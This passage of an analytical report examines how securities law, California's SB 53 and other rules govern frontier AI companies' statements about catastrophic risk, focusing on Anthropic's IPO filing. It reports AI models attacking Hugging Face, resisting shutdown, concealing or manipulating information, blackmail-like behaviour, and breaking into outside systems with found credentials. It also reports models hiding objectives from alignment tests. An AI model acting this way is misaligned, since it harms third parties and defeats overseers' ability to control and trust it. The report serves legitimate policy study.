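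Both rulings assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true, so neither decided whether the company had committed fraud. Courts elsewhere disagree with these rulings. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit treated risk warnings as statements about the future that could not mislead investors about the present. But Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, where federal judges must follow the Ninth Circuit.

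If OpenAI went public, it would be risky for it to warn that its agents *could* attack outside computers without mentioning that they had attacked Hugging Face. It is less clear how similar an incident must be to the risk in the warning, such as whether a model that escapes a test environment but does no damage counts as a loss of control. The company could say that it warned only about a catastrophe, which hasn't occurred. Shareholders could answer that a small escape is the same kind of event and that they wanted to know about it. Under the Facebook ruling, the shareholders have the better argument if the warning was about models escaping, and the company does if it was about mass casualties.

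Lawyers have responded partly by changing the wording around the warnings. Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks* recommends an introductory statement that risk factors are management's opinions about the future and "do not contain factual assertions about past events". This might help in a close case. It probably would not protect a company that hid a serious incident, since the Court said in *Omnicare* that an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts behind it.

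### Why lists of warnings grow

A lawyer who adds a warning to a prospectus takes little risk, because someone who decides not to buy after reading it has no claim under Rule 10b-5, even if the company deliberately exaggerated. The Supreme Court established this in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975). Blue Chip, which ran a trading-stamp scheme for shops, had to offer cheap shares to retailers under an antitrust settlement. One retailer alleged that the company had deliberately made its prospectus too gloomy so that retailers would refuse the shares and it could sell them to the public at a higher price. The Court dismissed the claim because the retailer had neither bought nor sold any shares.

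Leaving out a warning is much riskier than including one. If the danger materializes and the share price falls, many buyers will have a measurable loss and a reason to search the prospectus for omissions. If a lawyer thinks a paragraph about AI-designed pathogens has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defeating a $5 billion claim, that paragraph is worth $5 million to the company on average, and it takes perhaps an hour to write. The same reasoning applies to dozens of other dangers, which helps to explain why Anthropic has roughly 90 pages of warnings.

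The law encourages a company to warn about more dangers, but not to use numbers or stronger language to say how serious it thinks each one is. Writing "We think there is a 10% chance of human extinction" could frighten customers and legislators, and would probably protect the company little better than writing "advanced AI could pose existential risks". A long list of dangers can also make the largest one seem smaller, if it appears between paragraphs on exchange rates and office leases.

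The SEC amended Item 105, its rule on risk factors, in 2020, expecting the change to reduce generic warnings and potentially shorten the section, according to the National Law Review. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, still thinks risk factors are too long and defensive. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* reports that Atkins and a senior colleague suggested standard baseline risks or protection from lawsuits. A standard paragraph on AI catastrophe would give investors less to read, but they could no longer compare how developers describe the danger. Protection from lawsuits might encourage companies to write more frankly, but it would also remove much of the penalty for leaving something out.

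### When overstating a danger breaks the law

The SEC has punished companies for exaggerating what their AI could do. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 in total to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for staff to take orders, although most orders needed human help. Three months later the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million, alleging that contractors completed the app's supposedly automatic purchases by hand.

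These cases concerned ordinary boasts, but a frightening boast could also break the law. If executives told investors that their model could break into any bank, when their own tests showed that it usually failed, they would be lying about its capability. Investors who paid too much for the shares could sue when the truth came out. An executive who says there is a 25% chance that AI will go terribly wrong is much safer legally, because that is an opinion. To win, investors would have to show that the executive didn't believe it or had left out facts that undermined it.

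A warning that lowered the share price could also lead to a lawsuit. The shareholders who sued in *Basic* had sold their shares and said the company's false denials had kept the price too low. A company that exaggerated a danger just before buying back its own shares might face a similar claim from the people who sold to it.

Lawyers suing over an exaggerated danger would first have to establish whether the exaggeration raised the share price, which would have hurt buyers, or lowered it, which would have hurt sellers. The evidence on how such warnings affect share prices is so thin that an expert for the company could plausibly argue that the warning had no effect. This is another reason to expect few such cases, even if companies do exaggerate.

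### What can executives say around an offering?

A company generally may not offer shares to the public before it files its registration statement. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly, so an interview that excites investors about the business can count as one even if nobody mentions shares. Companies can publish a short notice with limited facts under Rule 135, as Anthropic did in June 2026. They can also keep giving customers the factual information they normally publish, and can privately ask large institutions whether they might invest.

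After the public filing, executives can pitch the shares in person, but written offers must follow the rules for prospectuses. If a company breaks these rules, the SEC can delay the offering, and buyers may be able to demand their money back within a year. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO. Google responded to the possible violation by adding the interview to its prospectus, which made the company legally responsible for what the founders had said.

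Quiet-period rules restrict selling shares, so they do not prevent a company from reporting an accident to a regulator or warning users about a dangerous flaw. A plain account of a failed safety test is therefore less likely to cause trouble than a claim that a new model is powerful enough to change the world. Lawyers may still advise silence on both, because executives who describe a danger can easily start talking about how advanced their technology is.

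Regulation FD stops listed companies from giving important news to selected investors first, but it does not yet apply to a company preparing its IPO. Executives can therefore tell large investors more in private meetings than they tell the public, although they must not lie. According to Dunshee (2026), the SEC began reviewing the quiet-period rules as outdated in 2026, and Atkins asked for public comments by July 27. Looser rules would make it harder for companies to excuse silence about safety, but would also let them advertise frightening capabilities more freely to small investors.

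### Investors have rights that the public lacks

All of these rules protect people who trade shares. Suppose a company hides evidence that its model can help make a pathogen, and someone uses the model to start an epidemic. An investor who lost $500 when the shares fell could sue under securities law, but a person who caught the disease could not unless they owned shares. That person might have a claim under other laws. DMNews wrote about Anthropic's warning to investors, "Nobody asked the rest of us". Anyone can read a prospectus, but securities law doesn't give the public a right to an accurate one.

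The SEC is also moving away from disclosure about wider harms. *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) proposes to withdraw the agency's climate disclosure rules. Atkins is reviewing Regulation S-K to remove requirements that don't produce material information, according to Cooley's *February 2026 One-Minute Reads* (2026). An SEC with these priorities is unlikely to require a special report on catastrophic AI risk.

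Shareholders can ask a company for such a report by putting a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. In November 2025 the SEC's staff stopped ruling on most disputes about whether companies may exclude these proposals. Dunshee found that many companies excluded some in the 2026 season, but the overall share reaching a vote stayed about the same. The SEC may abolish the rule that gives shareholders this right. At Anthropic and SpaceX, the founders have the votes to defeat a proposal, so it would mainly be a way to embarrass management.

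Companies may soon update their risk warnings less often. The SEC has proposed letting them file a report every six months instead of every quarter, and the new report would include material changes to their risk factors. Large companies would have 40 days after the half-year ends to file it, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. A danger that a company discovered in January might then first appear in its regular reports in August instead of May.

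Another SEC proposal, from May 2026, would reduce what many companies must disclose. *The OnRamp Gets Longer* (2026), by LKS, a law firm that represents investors, warns that all but the largest category of companies could omit some risk disclosures, as could newly listed companies during a transitional period. Whether Anthropic and SpaceX would benefit depends on how the final rules treat very large companies that are newly listed. If the SEC adopts the changes before the end of 2026, they could affect companies' reports as early as 2027, according to Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* (2026).

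### SpaceX's limits on lawsuits

Private lawsuits recover far more money for investors than the SEC does. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* reports that class-action settlements returned $3.7 billion to investors in 2024, compared with $345 million from SEC enforcement. Labaton brings such lawsuits, so it has an interest in making the comparison. The difference may have grown since then. Hodgkins writes in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale* that the SEC's new focus on fraud over technical violations has led to a drastic fall in enforcement.

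In September 2025 the SEC said it would no longer block a company's offering for requiring shareholders to settle disputes in private arbitration, as Intelligize's *SpaceX Goes Where No Issuer Has Gone Before* explains. SpaceX took advantage of this with bylaws that send claims under Rule 10b-5 to arbitration and keep claims about the IPO prospectus in a Texas business court, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. The bylaws also ban class actions, apparently wherever a shareholder brings the case, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026).

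The ban on class actions could matter more than the choice of court. If SpaceX misled investors and its shares fell 20% from the offer price when the truth came out, someone who had bought 100 shares would lose $2,700, far less than lawyers and financial experts would cost. Across all 555.6 million shares in the original offering, the loss would be about $15 billion, easily enough to justify a class action. Large funds could still pursue their own claims, but SpaceX would face much less risk of lawsuits from small investors.

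Few companies have followed SpaceX in requiring shareholders to arbitrate their claims. More than 330 other companies went public without such a requirement in the year after the SEC's change, according to *Why the SEC Should Reverse Course on Shareholder Arbitration Clauses*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Chief Investment Officer. Investors may dislike arbitration clauses enough to pay less for the shares. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also changed its law in 2025, and many lawyers think the new law prohibits these clauses.

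Arbitration would also make it harder for the public to find out whether a company had overstated or understated a danger. In a class action that survives the early stages, the company usually has to hand over internal messages, and some become public in court filings. Arbitration is normally private. If xAI's staff had warned executives about a dangerous model, an arbitrator might read the messages and award an investor money without the public learning what the executives knew.

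## Which other laws govern what a company and its staff say about risk?

Several laws restrict what a frontier developer can say about risk, even if it never goes public. The most specific is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026.

### California's ban on misleading statements

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than most people would. The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

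Human extinction would exceed the 50-death threshold, but it would count only if it came from a single incident of this kind. If people lost power to AI systems gradually, through thousands of small decisions, the definition might not cover it. A fall in a company's share price, however large, doesn't count as property damage.

A frontier developer "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic ..." from its models or about how it manages that risk. A frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The wording doesn't limit the ban to official documents, so it could cover an interview or a social media post.

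SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". Testers who honestly missed a published method of drawing out dangerous answers would probably qualify if they had searched competently. An executive who sincerely called a model safe after cancelling the tests might not, because the belief would hardly be reasonable. SB 53 is therefore stricter than Rule 10b-5, which requires intent or serious recklessness, and more lenient than Section 11, under which a company can be liable even for an honest and reasonable mistake.

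The penalties are small. Only California's attorney general can seek them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, which for Anthropic is less than a hundredth of a cent per share. It is unclear whether a company that repeats a false claim in 50 interviews commits one violation or 50. A developer with revenue below $500 million can break the law by lying but faces no penalty under it. Lawmakers originally proposed a maximum of $10 million and no good-faith exception, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature.

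### What California makes companies report

Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk tests, with the results, when they release a new model. About every three months they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the dangers from models they use internally. The public can't see the summaries sent to the state, but in a dispute about a company's honesty, an investigator could compare them with what the company told investors that month.

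Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which counts if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

California decided that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and in August it asked the state to extend the law to models still in training, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still listed better incident reporting among California's needs.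 A company can therefore keep quiet about an alarming escape without breaking SB 53, as long as it doesn't say anything misleading about it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came in February 2026, days after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI disputed the allegation, and Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

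OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. According to its tests and internal experts, GPT-5.3-Codex could not. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working independently, and that the company should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

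The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Before the accusation, OpenAI had given its reading of the framework in the safety report it published with the model. But the timing is still somewhat suspicious, because OpenAI clarified the promise only when it released a model that it would have had to hold back under a stricter reading. The dispute also shows a weakness in SB 53. A developer writes the framework that the state enforces, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less or writing more vaguely. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

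The same critics raised a similar objection after the Hugging Face attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune in July 2026 that the model involved seemed to have reached "critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to put safeguards in place before continuing to develop a model at that level.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's version, the RAISE Act, will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed a heavily amended version in March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million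 for each later one. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident, but it lacks whistleblower protections of the kind in SB 53, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which requires outside evaluation where California and New York leave it optional. That could make misleading statements easier to detect, since someone outside the company would have seen the tests.

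The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation. Since August 2025, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe have had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, gives the details. Signatories send the office a report on each model's risks and have two to 15 days to report an incident, depending on its type. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt.

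Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, 600 times California's limit for one violation. The Commission can impose such a fine on a company that gives it misleading information. But unlike SB 53, the AI Act has no general ban on misleading the public about catastrophic risk, so a false claim in a television interview would not violate it unless the company also misled regulators or neglected its other duties.

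The Trump administration wants a single, lighter national standard. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and Congress was still deadlocked in August 2026. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law overrides it, but in November Ziosi and colleagues were advising California on how to implement it.

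### Older laws may cost more

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on the title page of its complaint. The California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of assuring customers and the public that it tested models in secure environments with constant oversight, while failing to follow its internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

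Unfair competition law has no special definition of catastrophe, so the state doesn't need to show a danger to 50 people. It also doesn't have to prove that a misleading statement was deliberate. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but a court may find many violations. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If a court counted each customer who saw a false safety claim as a separate violation, an AI company could owe far more under this law than under SB 53.

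State attorneys general can also demand a private company's internal records. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), several asked OpenAI for everything it had on earlier break-ins by its models, and for staff concerns and complaints about safety. Such records could show what executives believed.

### Which staff can speak?

In June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". An analysis by the California State Assembly quotes their complaint that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

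SB 53 partly fills that gap by protecting employees who reasonably believe their company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and report on it to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

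But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who comes across an alarming test result may therefore have to rely on an older California law, which protects employees who report suspected illegality to the authorities. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' objection that late amendments left too few people covered. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

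Federal securities law adds three protections, and only one of them starts with a listing.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies that have to file public reports with the SEC, if they reasonably believe that they are reporting fraud against shareholders or certain other federal violations. It has applied to SpaceX since June 2026 and to Anthropic since November, but not to OpenAI. It covers employees who complain only to their boss, and the Supreme Court has extended it to people who work for a listed company's contractors. The act probably protects an engineer who says that the company is lying to investors about a model's danger, but probably not one who says only that the model is dangerous.

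The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 rewards people whose information helps the SEC win more than $1 million in penalties. They receive 10% to 30% of the money, so a $100 million penalty would bring them at least $10 million. That could easily exceed what an employee would lose on their shares. The act also protects them from retaliation, but only if they reported to the SEC and not just to a manager. It covers private companies too, because they can commit securities fraud when they sell shares.

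SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from obstructing a person who wants to report a possible securities violation to the SEC, including with a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies, so it already applied to OpenAI in July 2024, when whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to get OpenAI's permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to report and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The SEC had fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over similar terms in 2023.

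### A false reassurance, before and after a listing

Suppose a California-based company with $20 billion in annual revenue finds in an internal test that its new model can guide novices through most of the steps of making a biological weapon. The chief executive reads the result, then says on television that the model "can't help anyone build a weapon".

| Law | Who can act | If the company is private | If it is listed |
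|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | The same |
| California's unfair competition law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors | Up to $2,500 per violation, and court orders | The same |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up to $600 million if the company also misled regulators | The same |
| Rule 10b-5 | The SEC | Fines and repayment of gains | The same |
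| Rule 10b-5 | Investors | Those who relied on the claim when they traded can recover losses | Those who traded at a distorted price can usually sue together |
| Section 11 | Buyers in the IPO | Does not apply | Applies only if the prospectus contained the claim |

SB 53 fits this case well, because the statement was specific and the chief executive knew it was false. The attorney general wouldn't need to show that anyone had lost money. A vaguer statement, such as "our model is safe", would be harder to punish.

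Listing makes the biggest difference to investors' claims. While the company is private, a fund that invested $500 million might show that it would have paid 10% less if it had known about the test, and so claim $50 million. But it would have to prove that it relied on the interview, and large funds usually ask their own questions. Suppose instead that the company is listed, and that investors buy 200 million shares after the interview and still hold them when a newspaper reveals the test. If the price falls by $5 as a result, they could claim up to $1 billion.

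The tester who ran the experiment could go to the attorney general under SB 53 whether or not the company was listed. After a listing, Sarbanes-Oxley would also protect an accountant who overheard the result and told a manager that the company was deceiving shareholders.

### Does any of this cover an exaggerated warning?

SB 53 bans false statements that overstate risk as well as those that understate it. If a chief executive claimed that a new model could design a pandemic virus unaided, knowing that it had failed every test, that would break the law. But the ban covers only statements about the company's own frontier models. It doesn't cover a prediction that AI could kill everyone in the 2030s, which is about technology that doesn't exist yet, or a claim that a rival's model is dangerous.

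The good-faith exception also protects most cautious warnings. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Altman had posted that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but was treating it as if it did. Altman's wording was stronger than the evidence, but OpenAI had published the uncertainty and its precaution seems reasonable. If a state punished such statements, companies would learn to wait for proof before warning anyone.

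Consumer law is more useful if a company exaggerates a danger to sell something. If a bank bought expensive protection because of a false claim about what hackers could do with a model, it would have lost money through deception. If a company's advertisements falsely described a competitor's model as dangerous, the competitor could sue under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false advertising.

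As with securities law, a company can avoid most of the legal risk by saying less. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and test summaries, but it does not require chief executives to answer questions about human extinction.

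## What have AI companies told investors so far?

Anthropic's prospectus is probably the fullest account of catastrophic risk any AI developer has given investors. The company's staff had already discussed the same dangers in public for years, so readers can compare the prospectus with what staff say elsewhere.

### How much Anthropic wrote

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reports that Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta, which went public in 2012.

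Length is a poor measure of candour, though. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, even though few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction. Lawyers have good reasons to add warnings, and much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary matters such as keeping staff and paying for computing power.

An early draft of Anthropic's filing already contained the warning about humanity's end, along with 80 pages on risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026) described the draft, which Reuters had seen, almost a month before Anthropic published the filing.

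### What Anthropic wrote about extinction

The sentence in Anthropic's filing that drew the most attention is 61 words long, less than a thousandth of the risk factors section. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes its opening: "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose existential risks if developers build and run them without appropriate safeguards.

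In this sentence, Anthropic reported that people are worried but did not say whether it agrees with them. It was more direct about AI's economic effects, writing "we believe" and predicting that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy". The company may have wanted to reassure investors, or its lawyers may have wanted a sentence nobody could prove false. People at Anthropic have obviously raised such concerns, whereas writing "we believe" here would have invited questions about who believed it and on what evidence.

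The condition about safeguards may matter more than the grammar, because an ordinary reader could take it to mean that Anthropic has appropriate safeguards or knows how to build them. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, had already written that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In the closest passage that Mills quotes from the filing, Anthropic warns that models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. That warning is milder than saying that there is no plan yet for the hardest part.

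Anthropic was blunter on page 186, outside the risk factors, where it wrote that misaligned AI could "corrupt institutional decision-making or cause large-scale harm through autonomous actions" that users can't see or understand (Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*). Lawyers usually keep such warnings in the section where they are required, so this passage is evidence of Anthropic's candour.

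### What it wrote about its own models

Anthropic described its existing models in much more detail. It told investors that the models had tried to resist shutdown, concealed or manipulated information, and behaved in ways resembling blackmail. It wrote that its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It also admitted that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". This wording avoids presenting a past failure as a mere possibility, which courts in California have faulted other companies for doing.

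Several less famous warnings are more worrying when read together. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, according to Nolan. It warned that a misaligned model "could undermine that work", and that its alignment tests may become less reliable as models get better at hiding their objectives. Carpenter also quotes warnings that a flaw in one model could pass to its successors and compound, and that Anthropic might notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress only afterwards.

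Many safety researchers fear something like the following scenario. A model with a hidden flaw helps write the tests for the next model, which inherits the flaw, passes the tests and helps build a third, all faster than the staff can follow. Anthropic told investors about each part of this scenario, but in the passage about inherited flaws it described the consequence as a threat to the company's "ability to deploy the most advanced, capable, and useful AI models".

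The warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe is the closest thing to an estimate of the harm. Insurers worldwide hold many hundreds of billions of dollars against losses, so the company evidently had a very large disaster in mind.

Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. The company told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

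Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) had been more critical, judging the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. This is compatible with what investors read, since a model can be dangerously reckless without having a secret goal. Mills's summary of the filing repeats the reassurance but does not mention the recklessness.

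The researchers said they first searched about 141,000 test transcripts, found three incidents and announced them in July. But that search had missed some transcripts, and they found the fourth in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had not been preparing records for an outsider, it might have told investors in good faith that there were three incidents. The four don't include an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5.

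### What its staff said in public

Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned on September 8. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. David Sacks, who usually accuses Anthropic of exploiting fear, said the IPO "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

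Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," Hubinger wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the decade. Hubinger also said the risk from current models was low, a caveat most headlines left out. The worry was about future systems that can improve themselves. Someone with both views could happily use Claude at work and still think the company was heading towards a disaster.

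Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. The nonprofits suing AI companies cite 25% as his estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that most people survive. His estimate for extinction alone may be lower.

In September he also warned that an AI system might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet in as little as six months to a year, Ortutay reports. That would be between March and September 2027, within a year of the IPO. The filing includes a related warning, that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but that warning has no date. Amodei was describing what AI might be able to do, not predicting that it would do it. Even so, many investors would presumably want to know that the chief executive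 thought it might be possible so soon.

Hubinger's caveat has some support. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that "expected harm from known misalignment is low" and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely. Six days before Anthropic published its prospectus, METR staff reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic can't rely on those limits for long, because it is trying to build more capable models.

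The reviewers had read an internal version of the risk report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR says that the company removed nothing and that no conclusions changed. Anthropic was therefore fairly open with the reviewers, who saw evidence that ordinary investors did not.

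Compared with these statements, the prospectus doesn't consistently overstate or understate risk. A reader who knew only its list of concealment, blackmail and resistance to shutdown might think Anthropic's current models more dangerous than the company does, but would probably greatly underestimate how worried its leaders are about future models.

### What investors heard in person

Anthropic made part of its roadshow public by posting a video in 11 chapters on its IPO website. One chapter is called "Frontier and safety research", three are named after other companies (Accenture, AIG and Bristol Myers Squibb), and the rest cover subjects such as Anthropic's advantages, computing power and finances. This balance is roughly what one would expect from a company selling shares, although the titles give little indication of what the speakers said.

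Executives also met investors in person. At an event hosted by JPMorgan Chase, one of the offering's lead underwriters, Amodei told the bank's head, Jamie Dimon, "We're very paranoid" about AI safety, according to AFP's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026). The remark presented a warning as a selling point, since worrying about safety sounds like a good quality in a supplier, but investors did not learn from it how likely Amodei thinks a disaster is.

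| Subject | To the public | In the prospectus | To investors in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei: 10% to 25%; Hubinger: above 10% within the decade | People have raised concerns that it could happen | "We're very paranoid" about safety |
| Self-improving AI | It could escape human control | Anthropic needs it to keep up with rivals | A "competitive advantage", according to Tegmark |
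| Slowing down | All developers should do it | Anthropic won't do it alone, according to Mowshowitz | Anthropic will take "as long as is necessary" |

The entries on self-improvement and slowing down draw on Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who thinks the danger from AI is severe, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. This supports Max Tegmark's charge that the company sells investors on a process its leaders call dangerous, although Tegmark accused it of doing so in private and Anthropic made the argument in a public filing.

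The statements about slowing down are harder to reconcile. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a commitment to let independent evaluators in, but to slow down only if the whole industry does. On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary, and the words DMNews quotes include no such condition. The difference matters to shareholders. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so a six-month pause that cut sales by 10% would cost about $3.4 billion in revenue, and could cost far more if rivals kept going.

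### Was the filing candid?

Mills called the filing "an unusually candid warning", but Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complained that the company mentioned existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", mostly treated misalignment as an ordinary technical problem, and played down how much it would sacrifice for safety. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

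Mills and Mowshowitz were partly answering different questions. Mills compared Anthropic with other companies that have gone public, hardly any of which warn about the end of humanity. Mowshowitz judged the filing against the danger itself and Anthropic's attitude to it. A prospectus could be franker than any before it and still understate what the people who wrote it believe.

Mowshowitz has the better case on extinction, because nobody could work out from "concerns have been raised" that the chief executive puts the odds of disaster at 10% or more. But Anthropic's disclosure of recent failures supports Mills. It told investors about the stolen credentials and the personal information, although a vaguer sentence about "security incidents" would have been less embarrassing. Some critics expect the opposite, that AI companies will talk about a distant apocalypse to distract people from present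 failures. A simple explanation is that a company can be sued for hiding a past incident, but no rule makes it state how likely it thinks human extinction is.

One objection is that Amodei's and Hubinger's views are not necessarily Anthropic's. Other directors and executives may think extinction very unlikely, so the vague phrase "concerns have been raised" might be an honest compromise. Board papers could show whether it was. If they contained an agreed estimate of, say, 15%, the company would have understated its own view. If they recorded wide disagreement, the phrase would be a fair summary, though the range of estimates would still have told investors more.

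Anthropic's confidential drafts are now public, so anyone can check whether the warnings became stronger or weaker after June. The SEC normally releases its staff's letters to a company, and the company's replies, at least 20 business days after it finishes a review. Those letters should start to appear in the second half of December. If the staff had to press Anthropic to describe the break-ins, for example, the company would deserve less credit for describing them.

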